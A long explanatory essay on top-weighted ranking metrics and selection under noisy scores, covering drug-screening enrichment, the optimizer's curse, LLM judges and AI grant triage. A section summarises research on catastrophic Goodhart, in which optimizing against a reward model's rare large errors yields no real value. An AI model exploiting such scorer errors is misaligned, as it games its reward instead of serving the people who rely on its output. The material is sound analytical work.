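The choice of cutoff also matters, as the two enrichment factors for P and Q show. Truchon and Bayly add that the enrichment factor ignores the order of compounds on either side of the cutoff. Q would still score 50 at 1% if its five best actives were at ranks 6 to 10. BEDROC has no sharp cutoff, but the user must choose α, and raising it from 20 to 80.5 lowers P's score from 0.16 to almost zero. A laboratory that knows its budget can set the cutoff at the number of compounds it would test and count the actives among them. However, benchmarks are much smaller than libraries. Testing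 300 compounds from a library of 10 million means testing the top 0.003%, which is less than one compound in a benchmark of 10,000.

With so few compounds at the top, one active can change the result. In the example, each active in the first ten places adds 10 to the enrichment factor at 1%, so Q's would drop from 50 to 40 if one active fell from rank 5 to rank 11. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) warns that BEDROC can give a misleading sense of improvement. It recommends using the whole curve of actives found against compounds tested, with standard errors, which at least lets a laboratory see the result for the number of compounds it can test.

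All these metrics also classify compounds only as active or inactive, so a compound that barely binds counts as much as one that binds a thousand times more strongly. The tests on startup founders have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest weighting the actives by potency rank, which would partly fix this.

### Newer replacements

Brocidiacono and colleagues propose a "Bayes enrichment factor" that removes the ceiling. For a given score threshold, it is

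(share of actives above the threshold) / (share of random compounds above the threshold).

The Bayes enrichment factor equals the true enrichment by Bayes' theorem, and it doesn't depend on how many actives the test set contains. It needs only random compounds, not decoys, and with 1,000 of them it can measure enrichments up to 1,000. For one model on DUD-E, the ordinary enrichment factor in the top 0.1% was 42 and the Bayes version was 77.

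The noise remains, because a threshold that only one random compound in 1,000 passes leaves very little data. Brocidiacono and colleagues suggest reporting the highest value over all thresholds. This maximum tends to overstate performance because it selects lucky fluctuations, so they recommend relying on the lower end of its confidence interval.

They also built a benchmark, BayesBind, in which the actives and the random compounds come from the same source. On a subset meant for machine learning models, a neural network called Banana had a median AUC of 0.72 on the validation targets, against 0.57 for the docking program Glide. But in the first 1% of the list, Glide had an enrichment of 2.3 and Banana only 0.2, which is worse than random picking. The confidence intervals for the two enrichments overlap, and the gap was smaller on the test targets, so this is only weak evidence that Glide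 is better at the top of the list. It does show that a good AUC does not guarantee good enrichment.

Another approach uses the compounds' scores as well as their order. *Predictiveness curves in virtual screening* estimates each compound's probability of being active from its score, then measures how far those probabilities differ from the average in the first part of the list. On RXR, this "partial total gain" put Surflex-dock back ahead of ICM, by 0.31 to 0.03. ICM had ranked the actives well, but its scores predicted the probability of activity poorly, so they would not help a laboratory set a score threshold for a new library.

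### AI affinity models on real screens

Decoy benchmarks may overstate the performance of a model that has learned how decoys differ from actives, so results from laboratory tests are more informative. Much of the recent work uses Boltz-2, an AI model from 2025 that predicts how a compound sits in a protein and how strongly it binds. Boltz-2 is worse than AlphaFold 3 at predicting structures, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), but screening depends more on predicted binding strength.

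Cecchini and Sinenka (2026), in *Rise of AI Technologies in Virtual Screening*, tested Boltz-2 on compounds for ten protein targets. Earlier screens of very large libraries had selected these compounds, and laboratories had then tested them. Boltz-2 separated actives from inactives best, with a success rate twice that of any other method for rescoring the lists. This is a hard test because another program had already picked out every compound as promising. But it measures how well Boltz-2 re-sorts a shortlist, which is easier than picking a shortlist from billions of compounds.

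Furui and Ohue (2026), in *Adapting Boltz-2 with limited experimental activity data improves early enrichment*, ranked about 50,000 compounds for each of eight targets, using results from real laboratory screens. Around 1% of the compounds were active. The top 300 compounds in the standard Boltz-2 ranking included between 9 and 107 actives, depending on the target, so a laboratory testing them would have had a hit rate of 3% to 36%.

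Furui and Ohue then trained Boltz-2's binding predictor on the test results for those 300 compounds and reranked the rest. Three top-weighted metrics improved by very different amounts. One of them, average precision, is the hit rate at each point in the list where an active appears, averaged over all the actives.

| Metric | Before training | After training | Typical improvement (geometric mean over targets) |
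|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.052 | 0.134 | 2.14-fold |
| EF at 1% | 10.9 | 19.6 | 1.77-fold |
| BEDROC (α = 20) | 0.301 | 0.370 | 1.21-fold |

The same change therefore more than doubles performance or raises it by a fifth, depending on the metric. BEDROC spreads most of its weight over the first 4,000 or so compounds, while the enrichment factor counts only the first 500, and average precision is especially sensitive to the first few. For a laboratory that tests 500 compounds, the enrichment factor is the relevant metric. If 1% of the library's compounds are active, the hit rate among those 500 rises from about 11% to about 20%.

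The retrained model recovered about as many actives from the top 10% of the old ranking as from the whole ranking. The order of the other 90% barely affected the final selection, although it would strongly affect AUC.

These studies use compounds that had already been tested, whereas in a prospective screen a laboratory tests the model's new picks. According to LabCritics' *BoltzMol-1, BoltzProt-1 and the Boltz API*, the makers of Boltz-2 report that their BoltzMol-1 system found confirmed actives for 6 of 10 hard targets, with only 28 to 51 compounds tested per target. Deep Origin reports that 30.6% of the compounds it tested against a protein called CD73 were active, about 100 times the hit rate of an earlier machine learning screen. These results are impressive, especially because very large libraries contain many compounds that score highly by mistake. But both come from the developers,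 and a hit rate does not measure how many actives the model missed or how strong the actives were. The hundredfold comparison is also between two separate screens, which may have differed in more than the model.

### Better prediction or more screening

A company can improve the top of its list by predicting better or by screening more compounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, compared the two with a simple model. Each candidate has a score Y from a screening method and a true outcome R, such as how well the drug would work in patients. The two follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, which Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity. A candidate passes if Y exceeds a threshold y and is a real success if R exceeds a threshold r. The hit rate is then

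P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y).

Screening more candidates allows a stricter threshold. A company that wants ten compounds can take the best 1 in 1,000 from a library of 10,000, or the best 1 in 10,000 from a library of 100,000. If 1% of all candidates would succeed, the formula gives these hit rates:

| Correlation with true outcome | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
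| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% |

Starting from a correlation of 0.5, an increase of 0.1 has about the same effect as screening ten times as many compounds. Starting from 0.1, the same increase doubles the hit rate, while screening even a hundred times as many compounds would raise it only to 3.0%. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, changing the correlation by 0.1 had a larger effect than changing the number of compounds screened tenfold. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise.

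The calculation applies to faster AI models. *Boltzina* (2025) describes a version of Boltz-2 that is about seven times as fast in its standard setting but somewhat less accurate. With the figures above and a starting correlation of 0.5, the extra speed would be worthwhile only if the correlation fell by less than about 0.1. The paper's solution is to screen with the fast version and re-evaluate the best candidates with the full one.

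However, Scannell and Bosley show that a second stage can lower the hit rate if its scores agree closely with the first stage's but only weakly with the true outcome. A company that checks one AI model's choices with another trained on much the same data could run into this problem.

Scannell and Bosley developed the model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratories became far more productive. They hypothesize that the best disease models led to good treatments and then fell out of use because those diseases no longer needed new drugs, which left researchers with faster screening based on less valid models. Their calculation shows that this could account for the trend, but doesn't establish that it was the cause.

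Scannell and Bosley's predictive validity is an average-case metric, since it is a correlation over all candidates. It works in their model because, under a bivariate normal distribution, a method with a higher correlation is also better at the top of the list. P and Q don't fit that assumption. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions and often found similar results, so the case for better prediction over more screening is fairly robust. But a laboratory comparing how well two real models predict still has to check the top of each list.

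### Finding the papers that others will cite

A funder or reader facing thousands of new papers has the same problem as the laboratory, but citations improve on yes-or-no labels by giving each paper a value. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a neural network to predict a preprint's citations from its title, abstract and date. They argue that Spearman's rho gives substantial weight to the order of low-impact papers, whereas their goal is to find the influential ones. They therefore also report two top-weighted metrics. One is average precision, counting the most-cited 5% of papers as hits. The other is the share of all citations that went to the 5% of papers the model ranked highest.

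The test covered 62,555 preprints from early 2024 and their citations over the next two years.

| Model | Spearman's rho | Average precision | Citation share of top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAI | 0.581 | 0.426 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.336 | 0.179 | 23.4% |
| Hermes 3 | 0.305 | 0.151 | 18.8% |

Rank correlation, the average-case metric, puts the models in the same order here as the top-weighted metrics do, so choosing by it would have picked the same model. But Hermes 3 is 9% below GPT-4o on rank correlation and 20% below it on citation share. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on average precision and 5% on citation share, so all three models place highly cited papers near the top more often than chance would.

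Citation share is similar to value captured, but it divides by the citations of all papers instead of those of the most-cited 5%. If that 5% held 60% of all citations, for example, MIRAI would have captured 61% of the available value.

Li and Jacobson chose GPT-4o and Hermes 3, both old models, because their training data ended in 2023 and so contained no information about how the test papers fared. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well current language models would do. MIRAI also had the advantage of training on millions of papers and their citations, while the language models estimated citations from a prompt alone.

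Although Li and Jacobson want to find the top papers, they trained MIRAI to minimise squared error on the logarithm of citations and kept the version with the highest rank correlation. Taking logarithms stops a few famous papers from dominating the training, but it also greatly reduces the penalty for errors on them. Choosing the version with the best average precision or citation share would have matched the stated goal more closely, though the choice would have been noisier.

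Li and Jacobson also used MIRAI to choose among research ideas that a language model had written. In each trial, MIRAI picked the best of 32 proposals, and another language model, GPT-5.4, compared its pick with Claude Haiku 4.5's. GPT-5.4 chose Haiku's pick in 62% of trials and MIRAI's in 22%. When MIRAI was the judge, it chose its own pick 96% of the time, as expected, since it had picked the proposals it scored highest. Nobody has carried out these proposals, so there are no citations to settle the disagreement.

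## How picking the highest scores magnifies rare errors

The proposals that MIRAI scored highest may be good, or MIRAI may have overrated them. In a long list, the highest scores usually reflect some of both.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three projects are equally good, and someone estimates the value of each with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 equally good projects, the highest estimate will be too high by 2.0 on average, and with 1,000 projects by 3.2. An option chosen because it has the highest estimate will therefore tend to turn out worse than estimated, an effect Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

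The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because the option with the highest score is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the gap between neighbours equals the standard deviation of the errors, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54. (The original paper reported this overestimate as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) If the gap is three times as large, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

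The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average. If true values and errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero,

E[value | score] = score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If errors vary as much as values do, the fraction is one half, and an item that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average.

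Shrinking preserves the order of the scores when every item has the same error variance, but it can change the order when error variances differ. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A proposal in a familiar field scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5, and a speculative one scores 3 with an error variance of 2. Their expected true values are 1.33 and 1, so the familiar proposal is the better choice despite its lower score.

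Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the normal model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model proposed four rewrites. Hu and Tang picked the one that scored best on a small set of test questions, then measured its advantage over the average rewrite on other questions. With 16 test questions, the advantage on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of the advantage on the test questions, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points, but it overstated how reliable the scores were where the rewrites' effects had heavy tails. Anyone who picks the top model from a leaderboard faces the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that correcting the scores reduces the inflation, although nearly tied models remain hard to rank.

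Biases that models share can cause the winner's curse, as random noise can. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could beat a random one. They tested a common method, which trains a model to predict who would find work where, assigns people by its predictions, and then uses predictions again to estimate the benefit. The estimated employment gains were around 60%, but the true gain was zero. They also prove that such false gains can arise when the model is accurate on new data and well calibrated, and even when a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. This is because both models can overestimate the same assignments, and picking the highest predictions favours those assignments. The real refugee programmes may still work,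 since their developers have now produced estimates that don't depend on a model's predictions.

### Rare, large errors

In the normal case, picking the highest scores is still the right policy. The scores are inflated, but a higher score always means a higher expected value. That relationship can fail when errors are rare and large.

Suppose true values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scorer gives the exact value for 99.9% of items but adds 10 to the scores of the rest, which are random. By average-case metrics it is almost perfect, with an accuracy of 99.9%, a mean absolute error of 0.01 and a Spearman's rho of 0.998. Now suppose a funder accepts every item that scores above a cutoff.

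| Cutoff | Errors among accepted items | Average true value of accepted items | Average with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.00 | 5.19 |

Raising the cutoff removes hardly any errors, because an error adds 10 to an item's score, which lifts nearly every affected item above 5. But it quickly removes the items that deserve their scores. Of these, 17 times as many score above 2 as above 3, and 110 times as many score above 4 as above 5. The average value of the accepted items therefore peaks at a cutoff of about 2.4 and falls at higher cutoffs.

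Among a million candidates, the 1,000 errors score around 10, while the best correctly scored item scores only about 4.9. The top 1,000 are therefore all errors, and their average true value is 0, the same as for 1,000 items picked at random. The next 1,000 on the list have an average true value of 3.37, almost exactly that of the top 1,000 under perfect scoring.

The normal correction doesn't fix this. Because the variance of the errors is only 0.1, the correction shrinks every score by about 9%. A score of 10 becomes roughly 9, although an item with that score is worth 0, and a correct score of 3 becomes 2.7.

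The errors do more harm when there are more candidates. A pool of four has a 0.4% chance of containing an error, which rises to 10% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000. If the pool contains an error, it almost always gets the highest score. A test on 100 items would have a 90% chance of containing no errors, so a scorer could pass the test perfectly and then fail when an organisation uses the scorer on a large pool.

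### Which has the heavier tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when selection by score stops producing value. Their main concern is the training of language models on the scores of a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. But they also analyse the simpler case of accepting whatever scores above a cutoff t. Let the score be V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They prove that the expected value of an accepted item, E[V | V + X ≥ t], falls back to the average of all items, E[V], as t rises without limit, if

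- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible for it;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, an item with an enormous score most likely has an ordinary value and an enormous error. Picking the highest scores then does no better than picking at random, no matter how accurate the scorer is on typical items. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

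A second theorem covers errors with very light tails, such as normal or bounded ones. If V and X are independent and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the expected value of accepted items grows without limit as the cutoff rises. The theorem applies to the worked example, where no error exceeds 10. But the average value in that example doesn't regain its earlier peak until the cutoff passes 12, a score that only one item in about 50,000 reaches. The theorem's guarantee about the limit can therefore be of little use at the cutoffs people apply.

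For research decisions, the most important case is when true value itself has a heavy tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay on the same theorems, points out that value V and error X can be swapped in the first theorem. If value has a sufficiently heavier tail than error, the highest scores are almost entirely due to value, and the average error among accepted items returns to its ordinary level. A heavy tail in value can therefore make it safer to pick the highest scores, even though it makes average-case metrics misleading.

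When value and error both follow power laws, the third condition requires the tail exponent of value to exceed that of error by more than 1. Suppose the gap is smaller, with exponents of 2 for value and 1.5 for error. As the cutoff t rises, the share of accepted items that are real hits shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√t. But the value of each hit grows in proportion to t, so the average value of accepted items still rises without limit. A funder who looked only at the hit rate would abandon a selection method that was becoming more valuable.

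All of this assumes that errors are independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues accept is unlikely in practice. They give an example in which even light-tailed errors limit the expected value of the selected items. Values are standard normal, and the scorer makes normal errors with mean zero and variance 4 on items worth between −1 and 1, but judges all other items perfectly. Scores are unbiased at every level of value, yet the highest ones come from this middle group. As the cutoff rises, the expected value of accepted items approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but better items in the middle group need smaller errors to pass, so those that pass a high cutoff are mostly worth nearly 1.) A scorer that is reliable on excellent and terrible work but erratic on the large middle would behave like this.

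Selection can also do worse than chance when the errors depend on the items' true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example of the strong form in which the worst items tend to have the largest errors. As the cutoff rises, the value of the accepted items falls to the lowest possible level. A fraudulent grant proposal might fit this pattern if having no real results left the applicant free to promise more.

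There is limited evidence on whether the errors of AI scorers are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of scores from two small reward models and found distributions that looked mostly light-tailed, which they take as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. However, a sample of that size would probably miss errors that occur once in a million items. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

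### False hits in growing compound libraries

Virtual screening provides a direct check because compound libraries have grown about a thousandfold. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They drew random subsets of different sizes, from 100,000 molecules up, to see how the top-ranked molecules changed with library size.

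The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase. The scores of the very best molecules improved faster, but Lyu and colleagues inspected these molecules and found that gaps in the scoring function had inflated their scores. Some were in strained shapes that they would rarely adopt, and others were in the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 were in the wrong tautomer. Such artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

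Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with arithmetic. If 0.001% of molecules are artifacts that rise to the top of the ranking, a library of a million contains ten, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A laboratory that tests the top 100 would waste 10% of its tests with the first library and all of them with the second, even though the scoring program is equally accurate in both cases.

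Chemists usually check a docking program on known compounds before a large screen, but these checks are too small to reveal such rare artifacts. The artifacts also differ from one receptor to another, so fixing those found in one screen may not help with the next. Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the tests down the list, such as 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to rank one million. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Skipping down the list loses little when hundreds of thousands of molecules score well enough to make binding likely. It would lose more in a field where the best candidate is far more valuable than the thousandth. Another option is to rescore the top of the list with a second program, which helps if the two programs make different errors.

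Larger libraries can still give better results. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a screen of 2.6 billion molecules led to more potent compounds than a screen of 7 million, and to higher hit rates among the best-scoring molecules. The comparison is weak because the laboratory tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, but it agrees with the steady improvement that Lyu and colleagues saw below the very top. Larger libraries contain more real hits but also more false ones, so the gain depends on removing the false ones.

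### Choosing the best of four answers

When an AI judge chooses among only a few candidates, rare errors seldom matter, but the judge can still choose poorly even if its scores have a good overall correlation with the reference scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts that people had put to chatbots, with four answers to each, and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, high enough that many teams would consider the judge usable. But choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 score achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a random pick.

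The overall correlation of 0.47 comes mostly from some prompts getting better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's scores. A judge can get a high correlation by recognising that all four answers to a hard prompt are poor, but this doesn't help it choose among them. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and because so little of the variance lies there, it contributes only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47. A funder who has to choose between applicants in one field could be misled in the same way by comparing an assistant's scores with expert scores across several fields, if some fields have stronger applicants than others.

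Ties made the problem worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a sample of 500 prompts, two or more answers tied for the top score in 99% of cases, so the choice among them was random.

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two answers at a time and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Both recovery figures are higher because 500 of the pairs were easy, with one deliberately bad answer. But in the pairs where the separate scores had tied and the reference scores had not, GPT-5 chose one answer 98% of the time, and 78.5% of those choices were right, so it could often tell which answer was better even when it had scored them equally.

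The gain did not carry over reliably to choosing among four answers. When Landesberg had judges compare all six possible pairs of answers to each prompt, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so they are weak evidence that pairwise judging is worse, but they are a good reason to test it on the actual task before using it there.

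Other judges did much better with ordinary scores. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%, while Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the five judges, had 0.23 and 19%. All five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The choice of test cases can widen this gap. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between answers of similar quality.

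## Grant screening: agreement with reviewers as a stand-in for value

Landesberg could check each AI judge against reference scores for the same answers, but grant proposals have no such scores. The value of a funded project may take decades to appear, and most rejected projects are never carried out. Researchers who test an AI grader therefore compare its scores with those of expert reviewers, which measures agreement. Whether a grader that agrees with reviewers also finds the hits depends on how well the reviewers find them.

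Funders want help because applications are growing quickly. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, 12 funders in six countries reported a 57% increase between 2022 and 2025. Applicants' use of AI is one likely cause, and it also seems to make proposals less original (Times Higher Education, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, 2026). In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding, announced eight changes to its assessment methods. They include AI-assisted assessment and triage (a first sorting that decides which applications get further attention) by its staff (Salmon, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, 2026).

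### Six models and 2,267 applications

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and physical sciences. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored the applications using the criteria that UKRI publishes for its reviewers. Thelwall and colleagues varied the prompt's wording and averaged five or ten scores per application.

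The study measured performance only with Spearman's rho. It ruled out accuracy and mean error because the models' scores were higher on average than people's and much less spread out. In one engineering call, the reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a cutoff of 4 would reject a third of the applications by the reviewers' scores and fewer than 1% by the model's. A funder could use the model's scores to rank applications, but could not apply a cutoff chosen for reviewers' scores.

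| Comparison | Mean Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B and a single panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member and another | 0.38 |

The model's agreement with a single reviewer was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers, so the model was a little worse than one more reviewer would have been. Its agreement with the reviewers' average was 0.26, but that figure isn't comparable with the 0.24 because averaging removes some of the noise in the reviewers' scores. If a funder used the model to choose between two applications, the choice would match the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time.

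Panel members, who make the final selection, agreed with each other much more. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members interpret the scale more consistently. But they also see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement probably comes from having read the same reviews.

The study may understate what AI can do. The models saw only two sections of each application, while the reviewers saw all of it. For confidentiality, the models also had to run on a UKRI system cut off from the internet, which ruled out every frontier model. Gemma 3 27B is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Landesberg's judges differed widely in quality, so a stronger model might do much better on grants too. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of applications to use physics equipment in which correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the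 tool.

However, reviewers agree so little that even an ideal grader could not score very high. If two reviewers correlate at r and their errors are independent, the average of k reviewers correlates with the average of an unlimited number of reviewers at

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

If the correlation between individual reviewers' scores is 0.24, a model that perfectly predicted the consensus of the whole field would have a correlation of only about 0.70 with the average score of three reviewers. A model that recognised good proposals that reviewers tend to miss would score lower, although it would be more useful.

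Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test against a different measure, the funder's own eventual decisions. The organisation built a system of AI agents that made over a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals, then ranked the proposals with the Elo method used for chess players. On more than 200 past applications, this ranking was as good as the organisation's generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals it eventually funded. Ranking the whole pool cost about $200, against $3,000 for the usual process. This result is more encouraging than Gemma's, but the test still measures agreement with human decisions rather than the value of the funded work.

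### What a correlation of 0.26 would cost

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models like Gemma could help identify the weakest applications for quick rejection. The cost of doing so is the number of excellent applications rejected with them. A rough estimate is possible if merit equals the reviewers' average and if merit and AI scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, as in Scannell and Bosley's model. With both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance that an application of merit m scores below a cutoff c is

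Φ((c − ρm) / √(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The average merit in the top 1% is about 2.67. Rejecting the bottom half means a cutoff of 0, so with ρ = 0.26 such an application has a 24% chance of rejection.

| Correlation with merit | Share of the top 1% lost by rejecting the bottom sixth | Share lost by rejecting the bottom half |
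|---|---|---|
| 0 (random rejection) | 17% | 50% |
| 0.26 (Gemma, merit = average of the actual reviewers) | 4% | 24% |
| 0.38 (Gemma, merit = average of unlimited reviewers) | 2% | 14% |
| 0.49 (one human reviewer, same definition of merit) | 0.5% | 7% |

The last two rows allow for the noise in the reviewers' scores. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, each reviewer's scores correlate with the field's consensus at √0.24, or 0.49. Dividing Gemma's correlation with a single reviewer by 0.49 gives its correlation with the consensus, 0.38. Judged against that consensus, using Gemma to reject half of the applications would lose about twice as many of the best ones as using a single human reviewer.

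At a correlation of 0.26, rejecting half of the applications instead of a sixth saves three times as much reviewing but loses more than five times as many of the top 1%.

A heavy tail does not make these losses worse by itself. Suppose the value of a proposal is lognormal, with merit as its logarithm and σ as in the first section. Rejecting the bottom fraction p then loses a share of the total value equal to

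Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρσ).

With ρ = 0.26 and σ = 2, rejecting the half of proposals with the lowest AI scores loses 30% of the value, and rejecting the lowest sixth loses 7%. Raising σ to 4 reduces the loss from rejecting the lowest half to 15%, because under the normal model the most valuable proposals tend to get the highest AI scores.

That assumption is the one to worry about, and rank correlation can't test it. Suppose a grader behaved like the model in the table, except that it put all of the top 1% of proposals in the bottom half. Its rank correlation would fall by only about 0.03, too little to notice in a study of this kind, but a triage based on it would lose all the hits. Thelwall and colleagues could check for this by counting how many of the reviewers' favourites each model placed in its bottom half, although the top 1% of their sample is only 23 applications.

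### A network that let AI reject half of its applications

In June 2026, CRANE, a UKRI-supported network for cyber security research, opened a call with about £580,000 for grants of up to £50,000. CRANE (2026) welcomed "speculative and adventurous" proposals. It told applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions.

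The AI tool then rejected half of the applications before anyone had looked at them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics objected, CRANE promised in October to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

If CRANE's tool was about as good as Gemma 3 27B, it would have rejected roughly a quarter of the best proposals. It may well have been better. But cutting half the proposals leaves little room for error, and the panel's control over the final ranking couldn't bring back those the tool had already rejected. The call can fund only about a dozen full-sized grants, so losing two or three of the best applications would noticeably change the outcome. The reassessment could show how many winners the tool had rejected, if the new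 reviewers don't know which applications it rejected.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's hidden trial

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona was more careful. Its biomedical programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds around one in 20. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation trained three small language models on the texts and review scores of past proposals. The system flags a proposal for removal only if all three models independently place it in the lowest of three classes. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then check the proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes on to peer review.

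The foundation first ran the system in secret alongside the 2022 call, while every eligible proposal went through the normal process. The models unanimously flagged 116 of the 546 proposals. The human checkers would have restored 30, leaving 86 for removal, about a sixth of the total. One of those 86, which both checkers had agreed to discard, won funding in the normal process.

If the programme funded about 6% of proposals that year, removing 86 at random would have eliminated about five funded projects. Losing one is much better, and is close to what the normal model predicts for rejecting a sixth of proposals, though a single case is too little to confirm the model.

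The checkers made a second mistake, on a proposal the models had not flagged. The foundation had mixed 13 such proposals in with the flagged ones, and the checkers discarded one that later won funding. Both misjudged projects were very different from those that normally succeed in the programme. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warned the checkers that the models might flag proposals for being too unusual or innovative, since they measure only statistical similarity to past proposals. Bonelli found the same pattern among venture capitalists who adopted data tools.

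The human check did not correct for it. In the trial, the checkers restored 30 proposals, none of which reached an interview. In the 2023 call, when the system went live, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals and the checkers restored 35, of which one reached an interview and none won funding. Over the two years, the checkers restored 65 flagged proposals without recovering a winner, and missed the one winner they could have recovered. They had asked for their instructions to put more emphasis on originality, and worried that knowing a proposal had been flagged would bias them against it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues replied that restoring a weak proposal leads to only one unnecessary peer review, while confirming a wrong rejection may lose a valuable project, so checkers have good reason to restore any proposal they are unsure about.

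By 2025 the system was a normal part of the programme. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the models flagged 122 of 714 applications that year. The checkers restored 46 and the foundation rejected the other 76. The foundation funded 34 of the 638 that went to peer review.

### Selective labels

Every proposal in the 2022 trial still went to peer review, so the foundation could see whether the system had wrongly rejected a winner. Since 2023, the proposals that the system removes have received no review scores. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for accepted items, so wrong rejections stay hidden. Bouzón-Arnáiz told Nature on the foundation's behalf that the removed proposals had "no chance of being finally selected". If the 76 removed in 2025 had been as good as the rest, about four would have won funding. The trial results make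 that many unlikely, but the 2025 results can't show whether the system removed four would-be winners or none.

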